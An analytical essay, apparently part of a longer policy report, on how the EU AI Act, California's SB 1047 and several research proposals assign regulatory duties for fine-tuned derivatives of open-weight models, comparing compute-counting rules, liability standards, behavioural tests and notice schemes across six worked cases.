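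For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the same Act has a rule based on foresight. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Whoever makes such a change becomes the provider, so the original provider can take on more of the later work by assessing a wider range of changes at the start. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems lack this kind of initial assessment for a stated purpose, so regulators cannot simply copy the rule. A base-model provider could still publish the kinds of fine-tuning it had tested, which would at least show fine-tuners what its assessment covered.

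### The dispute over derivatives in SB 1047

California's SB 1047 assigned responsibility for all but the largest modifications to the base-model provider. Many open-model developers took this to mean that they would have to answer for changes made by people they didn't know.

Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised the objection in a joint letter that August. They supported the bill's goals, but compared a model's developer to the maker of a word processor, who cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They particularly criticized the duty to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives, and asked the legislature to divide responsibility according to what each party could technically do.

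Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that no developer can predict every use of a model, and that the bill would make developers "pull back and act defensively". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quoted a letter from Meta's Rob Sherman complaining of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote in a letter, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, that small companies have advanced models only because bigger ones share them. If the law held the original developer liable for misuse, she wrote, the natural response would be to stop sharing.

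Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had already answered some of this in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that existing law let people harmed by a model sue developers of any size. Under the bill's own liability provisions, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed. Wiener also denied that the bill required a "kill switch" for models the developer no longer controlled.

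Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) backed the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressing that it created no licensing regime.

By the end of August, amendments had addressed much of the criticism. The table draws on the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, a lawyer at an organization that supported the bill.

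| Objection | Amended rule | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can shut down downloaded copies | The shutdown duty covers only models and derivatives that the developer controls | Very little |
| Nobody can give assurance about unknown derivatives | "Reasonable care" replaces "reasonable assurance" | How much testing of possible modifications is reasonable |
| The provider pays for a criminal's changes | The provider answers only for harm that it caused or "materially enabled" | When a base model counts as having helped |
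| Fine-tuners inherit duties from earlier runs | Only someone who personally spends the full fine-tuning amount becomes a developer | Who answers for a long chain of smaller runs |

By this stage, the critics were wrong about the shutdown duty. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) listed it among the provisions opponents had misrepresented.

They had a better case on liability. The final text still required a provider to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and prohibited release if they did. A company publishing weights would have had to judge every modification it could reasonably anticipate, and could not have corrected a mistake after release. However, the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion would have covered the ransom note, but not cases where the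 model gave someone a dangerous ability they could not otherwise have had.

The phrase "materially enabled" would probably have caused the most litigation. Calvin's example is a criminal who could just as easily have built the dangerous model from scratch, so the provider's model made no difference. But hardly any criminal could build a base model that cost more than $100 million to train, the minimum for new models under the bill. The provider's better defence would be that another open model would have worked as well. If courts accepted that defence, each new open release would reduce the responsibility of every provider with a comparable model. If they rejected it, the amendment would rarely have helped the provider of a leading open model.

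Under the bill, a fine-tuner would become a developer only if it spent the full amount itself. Calvin explains that the bill would not add up successive rounds of fine-tuning because a fine-tuner might not know how much an open model had already received. Ordinary legal principles would deal with people who split a run on purpose. But if ten unconnected companies each stayed below the limit, none would become a developer, and only the original provider would be responsible for a model that the ten had largely remade.

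The amendments won over only part of the industry. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reported that they had earned cautious support from Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights closed. A later congressional letter, also published by the House Science Committee Democrats, objected that derivatives restricted in California could still be released in another state and reach Californians. Wiener maintained that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. This answers the objection for Meta, but not for an anonymous uploader who does no business in the state.

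In his veto message, Governor Newsom mainly criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. The veto left the forecasts about open release untested. Even if Newsom had signed the bill, it would not have applied to the open models of the time, because no publicly released model had reached 10^26 FLOP, as Wiener pointed out.

### Liability and the decision to release

The fear behind Lofgren's prediction is easy to express in numbers. Suppose that one derivative in 10,000 causes $500 million of damage, the figure at which SB 1047 treated a cyberattack on critical infrastructure as a critical harm, and that the base-model provider has to pay. For a base model with 500 derivatives, the expected cost is

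500 × (1/10,000) × $500 million = $25 million

That is nearly as much as training Llama 3.1 405B cost at Heim and Koessler's prices. With 6,000 derivatives, the expected cost is $300 million. This cost grows with the model's popularity, and the provider collects no fee from fine-tuners to cover it.

The accident rate is invented, though, and the calculation assumes that the provider pays for accidents regardless of the precautions it took. Under a reasonable-care standard, a provider that tested its model properly would owe little or nothing. The standard of liability probably affects a release decision more than the method of counting compute does.

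OpenAI did such testing before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst an outsider could do with the weights. The fine-tuned versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the weights.

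No compute threshold explains why OpenAI tested dangerous modifications of gpt-oss-120b before release. The model was trained with about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The tests show that a provider, at least one with OpenAI's staff and computing resources, can examine such modifications before release, and that doing so can support a decision to open the weights.

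Meta's conflict with the Commission is weaker evidence than it first appears. PPC Land reported that in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. He also predicted that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that build on them.

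Those are Meta's stated reasons, and the quoted remarks do not mention how regulators count fine-tuning compute. Meta's refusal to sign did not take any model off the market or exempt the company from the Act, since the European Commission lets providers prove compliance in other ways. But Meta lost the leniency that the AI Office promised signatories in the first year. OpenAI, Google and Mistral, which all publish some open weights, signed the code.

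There is no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a company keeping weights closed because of a rule on derivatives. Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly although it probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep good models closed, so even a sharp decline in open releases would be hard to attribute to regulation.

European guidance may even make closed providers responsible for slightly more than open-weight providers. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, the provider keeps the weights, and the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification. A company that publishes its weights gives up that control, so it has a stronger argument that someone else is responsible for later changes.

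### Licences, regions and compute figures

A provider that wants to keep some control can write limits into the licence, but it may then lose the Act's open-source exemption. The Commission's guidelines require that anyone be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. They disqualify licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Safety terms are acceptable if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. A ban on fine-tuning for weapons work would probably be allowed, but the audit rights and indemnities that Orrick recommends probably would not.

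This conflict matters only for smaller models, because models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption. Meta could have added reporting duties to the licence for Llama 3.1 405B without losing any exemption under this part of the Act. Its Llama licences had already restricted use since 2023, long before the Commission wrote its guidelines, by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

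Licence terms are also weak once a model starts to spread. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on Hugging Face tend to become more permissive from parent model to derivative, often in breach of the parent's terms. A reporting duty in the original licence may therefore be missing from the licence of a third-generation model.

A provider can transfer far more responsibility by keeping its model out of a region than any counting rule would. If it clearly and unequivocally keeps the model off the EU market, whoever builds the model into a system and sells that system there becomes the model's provider in the Commission's view. That company could then owe a provider's duties for the whole model, even if it spent only $700 on fine-tuning, or nothing.

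Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withhold its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. The terms still allow Europeans to use products that others build with those models, so the exclusion is probably too partial to stop Meta from counting as the models' provider.

Meta's exclusions don't look like a response to compute rules, since they depend on the type of data and not the amount of compute. In July 2024, Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for holding back multimodal models, and press reports traced the concern to data-protection law, not the AI Act. That same month, Meta released the text-only Llama 3.1 405B in Europe, although it was well above the systemic-risk threshold. Meta introduced a similar term in September 2024, seven months before the AI Office circulated its draft on fine-tuning.

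Counting rules create pressure to publish compute figures. The EU's fallback usually gives fine-tuners a lower compute limit when the base model's figure is missing, so a provider that wants them to build on its model has a reason to disclose the figure. But a provider whose model's training compute is near 10^25 FLOP also has a reason to keep its estimate low, because a higher one could trigger systemic-risk duties.

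The law does little to ensure that fine-tuners receive the compute figure. The European Commission lists computational resources in what a provider must document for the authorities, but not in what it must document for companies building on the model. Open-source providers below the systemic-risk class are exempt from both requirements. Meta published its figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, a year before the one-third test, so habit and scientific credit may have encouraged disclosure more than regulation has.

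If providers were training just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, their models should cluster there. Nine of the 14 open models in the earlier table of training compute are below it. The highest of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B at 7.9 × 10^24, is close to the 7.7 × 10^24 at which a cautious developer allowing for a 30% error would stop, but Alibaba released it in September 2024, ten months before the Commission published its 30% margin. The later models are either well below that level or, like Kimi K3, probably well above 10^25. Limited budgets and chip supplies explain this pattern at least as well as deliberate avoidance of the threshold does.

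The effect on adoption is just as hard to isolate. Cumulative counting would give small companies a reason to avoid base models above 10^25 FLOP, but they already avoid these models because the hardware is expensive. A useful test would compare derivatives of two models of similar size and quality, one slightly above a threshold that triggered duties and one slightly below. No law in force yet allows a clean comparison, because Europe exempts small fine-tunes and California's threshold is above every open model in the table.

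### Dividing duties between the two parties

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance," in which the provider tests the base model on standard benchmarks in a general setting and publishes the results along with known risks. The fine-tuner then tests the modified model in the setting where people will use it. One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance and discriminates because of patterns in the company's old records. Only the insurer has those records, so the base-model provider could not have found the problem.

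If something later goes wrong, the parties run the same input through a preserved copy of the base model. If the base model behaves properly, Hacker and Holweg consider it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification or its setting. The provider would generally not be liable for problems caused only by how someone applied the model, unless, for example, it had failed to give adequate instructions or warnings. Open weights suit this method because anyone can keep a copy of the original, while the provider of a closed model may retire it.

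The comparison is less fair when a base model is easy to corrupt, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Under a simple comparison, the fine-tuner would be held responsible every time. That is reasonable if the fine-tuner knew the data was bad, but not if the data looked ordinary and the provider knew of the weakness and didn't disclose it. In such cases, a fair result depends heavily on the exception for missing warnings.

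Hacker and Holweg combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured check for risks that the modification adds or increases, to decide when a fine-tuner takes on a provider's full role. This could distinguish the insurance model from the pathogen model. They also want a public database of models and modifications, and simpler procedures for small companies, which would still be liable for damage. But a fine-tuner must do some scanning to learn whether it has duties, so even the exempt majority would have work to do.

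Williams and colleagues put more of the responsibility on base-model providers because fine-tuners are so numerous and varied. One option they give is for providers to restrict how people can modify their models. A provider that runs fine-tuning on its own servers can refuse a dataset of pathogen protocols, but one that has published its weights cannot, so it has to rely on testing before release and on leaving a safety margin. If the tests show that a cheap fine-tune would make the model seriously dangerous, the only dependable precaution is not to publish it. Such a duty is therefore meant to deter some open releases, and the concern is that it would also deter releases that would have been safe.

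One scheme adds direct rules for fine-tuners where the provider's precautions aren't enough. Those precautions will fall short more often with open weights, because they are easier to undo. The case for duties on fine-tuners is therefore strongest where Europe's one-third test leaves them out.

Economic theory helps only indirectly in choosing between these schemes. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one provider and two competing companies that fine-tune its model and sell the results to consumers. The provider keeps the weights, pays for computing, and charges the companies for fine-tuning and use. The companies also pay to prepare their data.

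In this model, policies that make the two downstream companies compete harder on price help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Lower prices reduce what a company gains from a better product, so it may fine-tune less and quality may fall. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when those costs are low. Policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers, but they raise the provider's profits and reduce the downstream companies' profits.

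Qian and colleagues study competition policy and subsidies, not safety duties or liability, and the provider in their model never releases its weights, so their results can't show which counting rule is best. Their link between a fine-tuner's returns and its effort is still useful here. A duty that starts at a set amount of compute could likewise discourage a fine-tuner from training past that amount, while a flat registration fee would mainly affect whether it fine-tunes at all.

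The fees in their model also suggest that open providers are at a disadvantage. If a closed provider spent $200,000 on testing likely modifications, it could recover the money by charging 500 fine-tuning customers $400 each. An open provider would have to absorb the cost. Yet one such assessment, if it covered the predictable risks, could save 20 fine-tuners most of the $4 million they would spend on separate full assessments at the same price. Public funding for tests of the most popular open models would therefore make more sense than requiring each fine-tuner to repeat them.

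## Proposed rules between the two

Cumulative counting covers every derivative of a model above the threshold, while incremental counting covers almost none. Researchers have proposed several rules in between. Some change which compute is included, and others replace the count with a measurement of the modified model or with facts about its developer.

The six earlier cases are a test of the proposed rules, again with T at 10^25 FLOP. Cases 1 and 2 are the $700 insurance and pathogen fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B. In cases 3 and 4, further training adds about a third to the compute of a smaller base model, taking the total just past T. In case 5, most of the training is new. Case 6 is the chain of four unconnected fine-tuners.

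### A 15% minimum for fine-tuning compute

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining presented as fine-tuning. Under their proposed rule, fine-tuning compute counts toward the threshold only if it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. Developers would also have to notify the regulator when they pass 15%.

The figure is meant to be the smallest amount of extra training that detectably improves a model. The measure of improvement is loss, a model's average error in predicting text. Pistillo and Villalobos took their data from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so a fall of about 2% would be statistically significant. They then assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15.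 For a 2% fall, total compute has to grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The developer therefore needs 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the exponent applies to only part of the loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some errors, and no amount of compute can push the loss below that floor. The fitted formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* separates the floor from the rest:

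L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The floor is 1.69. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters P grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. If a developer divides extra compute between parameters and tokens in the best proportion, both terms are proportional to compute to the power −0.154, which is presumably the source of the 0.15.

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

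L ≈ 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.9367

Two per cent of this is 0.0387. All of that has to come out of the 0.2467 above the floor, which must shrink to 0.2080:

(0.2080 / 0.2467)^(−1/0.154) ≈ 3.0

So a 2% fall in Chinchilla's loss takes about three times the original compute, or 200% more, where Pistillo and Villalobos calculated 14.4% more. A fine-tuner usually keeps the number of parameters fixed, which leaves only the token term to reduce:

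(0.1632 / 0.1245)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.6

That is 160% more compute. Conversely, 15% more training lowers the total loss by only about 0.3%, well within the noise that the 2% requirement was supposed to exclude.

Other constants make the gap wider. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the published formula fitted it poorly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. With their corrected constants, the same 2% fall takes about five times the compute. Llama 3.1 405B is closer to the loss floor than Chinchilla, and even the original formula gives a multiple of almost eight for it at a fixed model size. The Llama figure is less reliable because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as models move further beyond the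 compute used to fit it. Still, all these versions give a multiple of the original compute that grows as models improve, rather than a fixed percentage such as 15%.

The formula also has a problem in the other direction, because it describes general pretraining, while fine-tuners choose their data for a purpose. According to *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), fine-tuning loss drops quickly with the first examples and then levels off. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a separate curve for each subject area, and another for the model's loss of performance on its original data. A short run can therefore improve a model greatly in one subject while making it worse at others.

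A fall in loss also does not reliably predict how much a model's abilities will improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of the cases they examined. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The additional training took little compute, though o1 also spent longer on each answer.

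In the three families of fine-tuned models that Pistillo and Villalobos plot (BLOOMZ, Flan and Minerva), fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute, so a 15% minimum would have excluded it too.

The 15% figure is best treated as a policy choice, and it does reasonably well on large modifications. It covers cases 3, 4 and 5, because each fine-tuner exceeds 15% and each total exceeds 10^25 FLOP. (A minimum of 160%, the corrected figure for Chinchilla at a fixed size, would cover only case 5.) The 15% minimum also shrinks the gap that Europe's one-third test leaves just below the threshold. A derivative could cross 10^25 FLOP uncounted only if its base had used more than 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 7.5 × 10^24 under the one-third test.

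In case 6, the first two fine-tuners add 20% and 17% of their parent model's compute, so the rule covers them. The third and fourth add 14% and 13%, so it doesn't cover them unless the regulator adds up the runs.

Read literally, the rule would cover the models in both Case 1 and Case 2, because leaving out the company's 10^21 FLOP still leaves Llama's 3.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos cannot have wanted this, because they say the rule would spare individuals and small organisations. A statute would have to add that a modification below 15% does not create a new model for legal purposes, but that would exempt the pathogen model as well as the insurance model.

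They estimate that a run above 15% would cost over $15 million, based on $100 million for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. At the European threshold, the smallest run that could bring a derivative under the rule is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $900,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices, which is still more than most small developers spend. They also give the example of models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which they say would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. This is harder to follow, because a fine-tuner would have to add another 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP to reach that threshold. They may have meant 15% of the threshold itself.

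Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar correction for model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of training a bigger one from scratch. They estimate that expansion saves 20% to 76% of the compute and propose that regulators adjust for this saving. The range is too wide to settle close cases, since an expanded model with a total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would count as anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

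### Leaving out open resources

Casper and colleagues start from a full count of a project's compute and subtract any spent on activities meant only to reduce risks to society, so that safety training never pushes a developer over a threshold. They also subtract the compute behind open resources that already existed, because records of that compute are often poor and anyone can already use the resources.

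The exception for a developer's own recent releases, for example those from the last six months, keeps a company from lowering its reported compute by splitting one project in two. Without it, a company could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it with another 2 × 10^24 and report only the second figure, although the total is 1.1 × 10^25.

A company could wait until the seventh month, but half a year is a long time to leave a leading model idle. The time limit benefits developers, and European guidance has no equivalent. The European Commission counts a provider's later training of its own model no matter how much time has passed. The exception also needs to treat formal partners as one developer, because otherwise a company could easily avoid it by having a partner publish the base model.

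For a fine-tuner with no connection to the base-model provider, the rule is the same as incremental counting and covers none of the six cases. The result is hardest to defend in case 5, because neither company has to assess a model that is above the threshold and mostly the fine-tuner's work.

Casper and colleagues do not settle what should happen when the open model was already above the threshold before fine-tuning. A derivative of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, could count as a 10^21 FLOP project or as a modified version of a model the law already covers. Their reasons are weaker in this case. Poor records matter little, because a regulator only needs to know that Llama is above 10^25 FLOP. Free availability is a good reason to leave the insurance model alone, but not the pathogen model, because the fine-tuner added its new ability.

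They also recommend itemised reports of cost and compute. If those reports named the open models a developer had used, a regulator could find the derivatives of a model that turned out to be dangerous, even if the total excluded the open models' compute.

### Measuring the change in behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two methods, comparing capability profiles and comparing answers. Each produces a number on which a regulator could set a limit. The researchers ran no experiments of their own and leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

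For the profiles, if the original's scores in the four cognitive domains are a1 to a4 and the modified model's are b1 to b4, the distance is

d = |a1 − b1| + |a2 − b2| + |a3 − b3| + |a4 − b4|

Mathematicians call this the L1 distance. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer it to the largest single difference because it accumulates over a series of changes. Suppose each fine-tuner in case 6 raises a different score by 0.3. After four runs, the L1 distance from the original is 1.2, while the largest single difference is still 0.3. With a limit of 1 on the L1 distance, the fourth model would count as new. The L1 distance from the original shrinks if one fine-tuner reverses what another did.

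For the answers, they use multiple-choice questions and a statistic called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. The adjustment matters because two good models often agree by both being right. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than the expected agreement. The full version uses the probability each model assigns to every option, and a simpler one uses only the chosen answers.

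An invented example using the simpler version shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. A test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and ten of them are about pathogens. The original model gets 800 right, including two of the ten. The pathogen model gives identical answers to the other 990 questions but gets nine of the ten right. The two models agree on 993 questions, and κ is 0.98, which looks like no change. On the ten pathogen questions alone, they agree on three, and κ is 0.12.

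So comparing answers can distinguish case 1 from case 2 if the questions cover pathogens, whereas capability profiles probably cannot. But neither method shows whether the model got better or worse. If a fine-tuner trained the model to forget hazardous biology, and its score on those ten questions fell from nine to two, κ would again be 0.12. A regulator concerned with risk would have to look at the scores themselves.

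Multiple-choice tests also reveal little about a model's tendencies. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of recommending urgent medical care dropped from 29.0% to 10.8%. The model might well have still answered exam questions correctly. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies to the profiles but leave this to future work.

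Because testing takes effort, they also consider proxies: the cost of the modification, its compute, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the change, such as the number of parameters altered. Only the strength of the change is available for quantised copies. To test a proxy, they suggest several experiments, including one that involves compressing GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits per parameter. All three models are small, so the results might not apply to models near a legal threshold.

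Pacchiardi and colleagues expect direct measurement to be "moderately burdensome". Running 10,000 questions of 200 tokens through both Llama 3.1 405B and its derivative takes about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP, which costs just over $2 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Hardware, staff time and a good set of questions cost far more, and a small developer is unlikely to have experts who can write questions about pathogens. A public body could write the test once and let every fine-tuner use it, though it would have to keep the questions out of training data.

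Even then, someone must decide how large a difference is too large. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) discusses this framework but still lists how much change creates a new general-purpose model as one of the Act's unresolved questions.

### Size and spending

A regulator could also base the rules on the developer instead of the model. Williams and colleagues consider limits based on revenue, market value or number of employees. These are easy to check and apply the law to organisations with resources, but they are poor indicators of risk. For example, the six cases don't specify the fine-tuner's size, and adding it would change who has duties without changing what any of the models can do. Size is more useful for deciding how heavy a duty should be, as California does with its revenue threshold.

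A spending limit would at least depend on the modification itself. A limit of $1 million would exclude cases 1 and 2, which cost $700 each, and cover the other four. Case 3 costs $1.75 million, case 4 just under $2 million, case 5 $6.3 million, and each run in case 6 about $1.3 million. The fine-tuner would not need to know anything about the base model, which is an advantage over the 15% rule.

However, the result depends on the price of computing. If that price halved, $1 million would buy almost 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and only case 5 would remain covered. A limit on spending alone would also cover someone who spent $1 million fine-tuning a small, harmless model, so it makes sense only for derivatives whose total compute is above the main threshold. Applying it therefore still requires a compute figure for the base model. As with a compute limit, a developer could avoid it by stopping just below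 it, and it would not cover the cheap removal of safeguards.

### Short notices and targeted tests

A law could extend Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as a first filter to derivatives. Crossing a threshold would create only a small duty, and any further duties would depend on information about the modification. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes compute as one of several possible triggers for testing capabilities directly.

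Other industries already work this way. Williams and colleagues write that European drug regulators let manufacturers make minor changes to an approved medicine after notifying them, while major changes need approval. In aviation, a company that modifies a certified aircraft must show how the new part affects the whole aircraft, but does not have to recertify the original design.

Their own proposal applies to fine-tuners of models that the law already covers. A fine-tuner would have to register if they knowingly altered the original model's safeguards in a significant way, or if there is another reason to think the risk may have become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the base-model provider, a marked improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute, for which they suggest an initial threshold of about 10% of the main one. The fine-tuner would then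 have to show either that the modification did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards deal with it.

This is the first of these rules that clearly separates case 1 from case 2 without testing every derivative. The insurance company has no reason to suspect a problem, while a company that trains a model on pathogen work plainly does. But the screen relies on the fine-tuner's judgement, and a company that weakens the safeguards by accident may never realise it has duties. The screen also stops at the first question in cases 3, 4 and 5, because the base model is below the threshold. Williams and colleagues intended this, since they want duties on fine-tuners to reinforce the existing regime without extending it to new models. A derivative can therefore pass 10^25 FLOP and remain outside the regime.

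*Silent Updates* (2026) proposes replacing vague references to "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- A large shift in capabilities or refusals, or a new dangerous capability, leads to a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in behaviour across many prompts leads to updated documentation.
- A change to a component around the model, such as its system prompt, content filters or access to tools, leads to disclosure.

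The proposal concerns updates to deployed models, and its numerical thresholds are only illustrations, but its structure suits fine-tuning. The pathogen model would need a re-evaluation, while the insurance model would probably need only new documentation. The last trigger also covers changes that involve no training, which no compute rule covers. However, a developer has to run the tests before it knows which duty applies.

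Every developer whose model is above 10^25 FLOP by cumulative counting could first file a short form that names the base model, describes the training data and states the intended use. The answers would determine which tests follow. An insurance company would file the form and perhaps run a standard check that the model still refuses dangerous requests. A biotechnology firm that trained Llama on pathogen protocols would file the same form, but its description of the data would lead to a test on that subject.

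Someone planning an attack would lie or not file. The notice is useful mainly for legitimate developers whose work creates a danger they have not examined, and as a record if something goes wrong. In cases 3, 4 and 5, the fine-tuners would need to assess the whole model instead of running only a targeted test, because nobody has had to assess the base model's systemic risk and there is no earlier result to build on. They have each spent over $1 million on training, so this is less disproportionate than it would be for a $700 fine-tune.

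The rules should make filing easier for repeated fine-tuning, because a company that retrains its insurance model every month would otherwise file twelve forms a year. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes a possible approach from American medical regulation. The Food and Drug Administration can approve a device together with a plan for future changes to it. Retraining that follows the plan and meets its acceptance criteria needs no new submission, and the agency recommends that manufacturers record versions that fail and not deploy them. The regulator has to review the plan once, so this saves work only for developers who update often.

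### The options compared

The first table shows how the rules apply to the six cases. It uses the 15% rule as its authors intended, with small modifications exempt. "Risk screen" refers to the sequence of questions from Williams and colleagues, and "notice" refers to the form just described.

| Case | 15% rule | Open-resource exclusion | Behavioural comparison | $1 million spending limit | Risk screen | Notice |
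|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless speciality | No | No | Probably not | No | No | Form, perhaps a refusal check |
| 2. Dangerous capability | No | No | Yes, with questions on pathogens | No | Yes | Form and targeted test |
| 3. Sum just over T | Yes | No | Unknown without testing | Yes | No, base below T | Form and full assessment |
| 4. Slightly larger run | Yes | No | Unknown without testing | Yes | No, base below T | Form and full assessment |
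| 5. Mostly new training | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | No, base below T | Form and full assessment |
| 6. Four in a row | First two, or all four if runs add up | No | Depends on the baseline | All four | Not the first; the others if the law covers their parent | All four; full assessment for the first |

The second table compares what each rule demands and misses.

| Rule | Who is covered | What escapes | What the fine-tuner must know about the base | Work for regulators |
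|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% rule | Fine-tuners who do substantial training and end above T | Small dangerous changes; chains, if runs do not add up | Its training compute | Checking a few large runs |
| Open-resource exclusion | Fine-tuners who use more than T themselves; developers who continue their own recent release | Almost all derivatives, including case 5 | Who released it and when | Very little |
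| Behavioural comparison | Developers of models that differ enough from the original | Changes the test does not ask about | Nothing about compute, but it needs a copy to test | Setting limits, writing tests and checking results |
| Developer size | Large organisations | Small firms with dangerous models | Nothing | Very little |
| Spending limit | Fine-tuners with expensive runs | Cheap dangerous changes | Nothing, unless the limit applies only above T | Checking accounts and updating the limit |
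| Risk screen | Fine-tuners of covered models who have reason to expect more risk | Accidental changes; bases below T | Whether the law covers it, and any warnings from its provider | Judging disputed claims about risk |
| Notice | Everyone whose model is above T | False or missing forms; strong models below T | Whether it is above T; its compute if it is slightly below | Filing forms and deciding who must test |

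The notice covers the most developers, but at 10^25 FLOP that is still only about 20 by the earlier middle estimate and 620 by the high one. The rules that need a compute figure are also vulnerable to misreporting by developers. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* discusses the problem of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones. Behavioural tests avoid that problem if the regulator can obtain both models.

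Composer 2.5 is a useful real case because it is far from the borderline. Cursor says it contributed 85% of the total compute, which implies, using Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, that Cursor added about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The 15% rule, the spending limit and the notice would all cover the model. The open-resource exclusion would too, since Cursor's own compute is more than three times the threshold. The risk screen would not cover it, because Kimi K2.5 is below 10^25 FLOP, so a law that used the screen would also have to treat Cursor as a developer in its own right to cover the model.

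Cursor did not initially disclose Composer 2's base model, which would have made some of these rules unworkable. A regulator could not have calculated a percentage of the base model's compute, looked the base up on a list or compared the two models' behaviour. It could still have applied a spending limit or counted Cursor's own compute.
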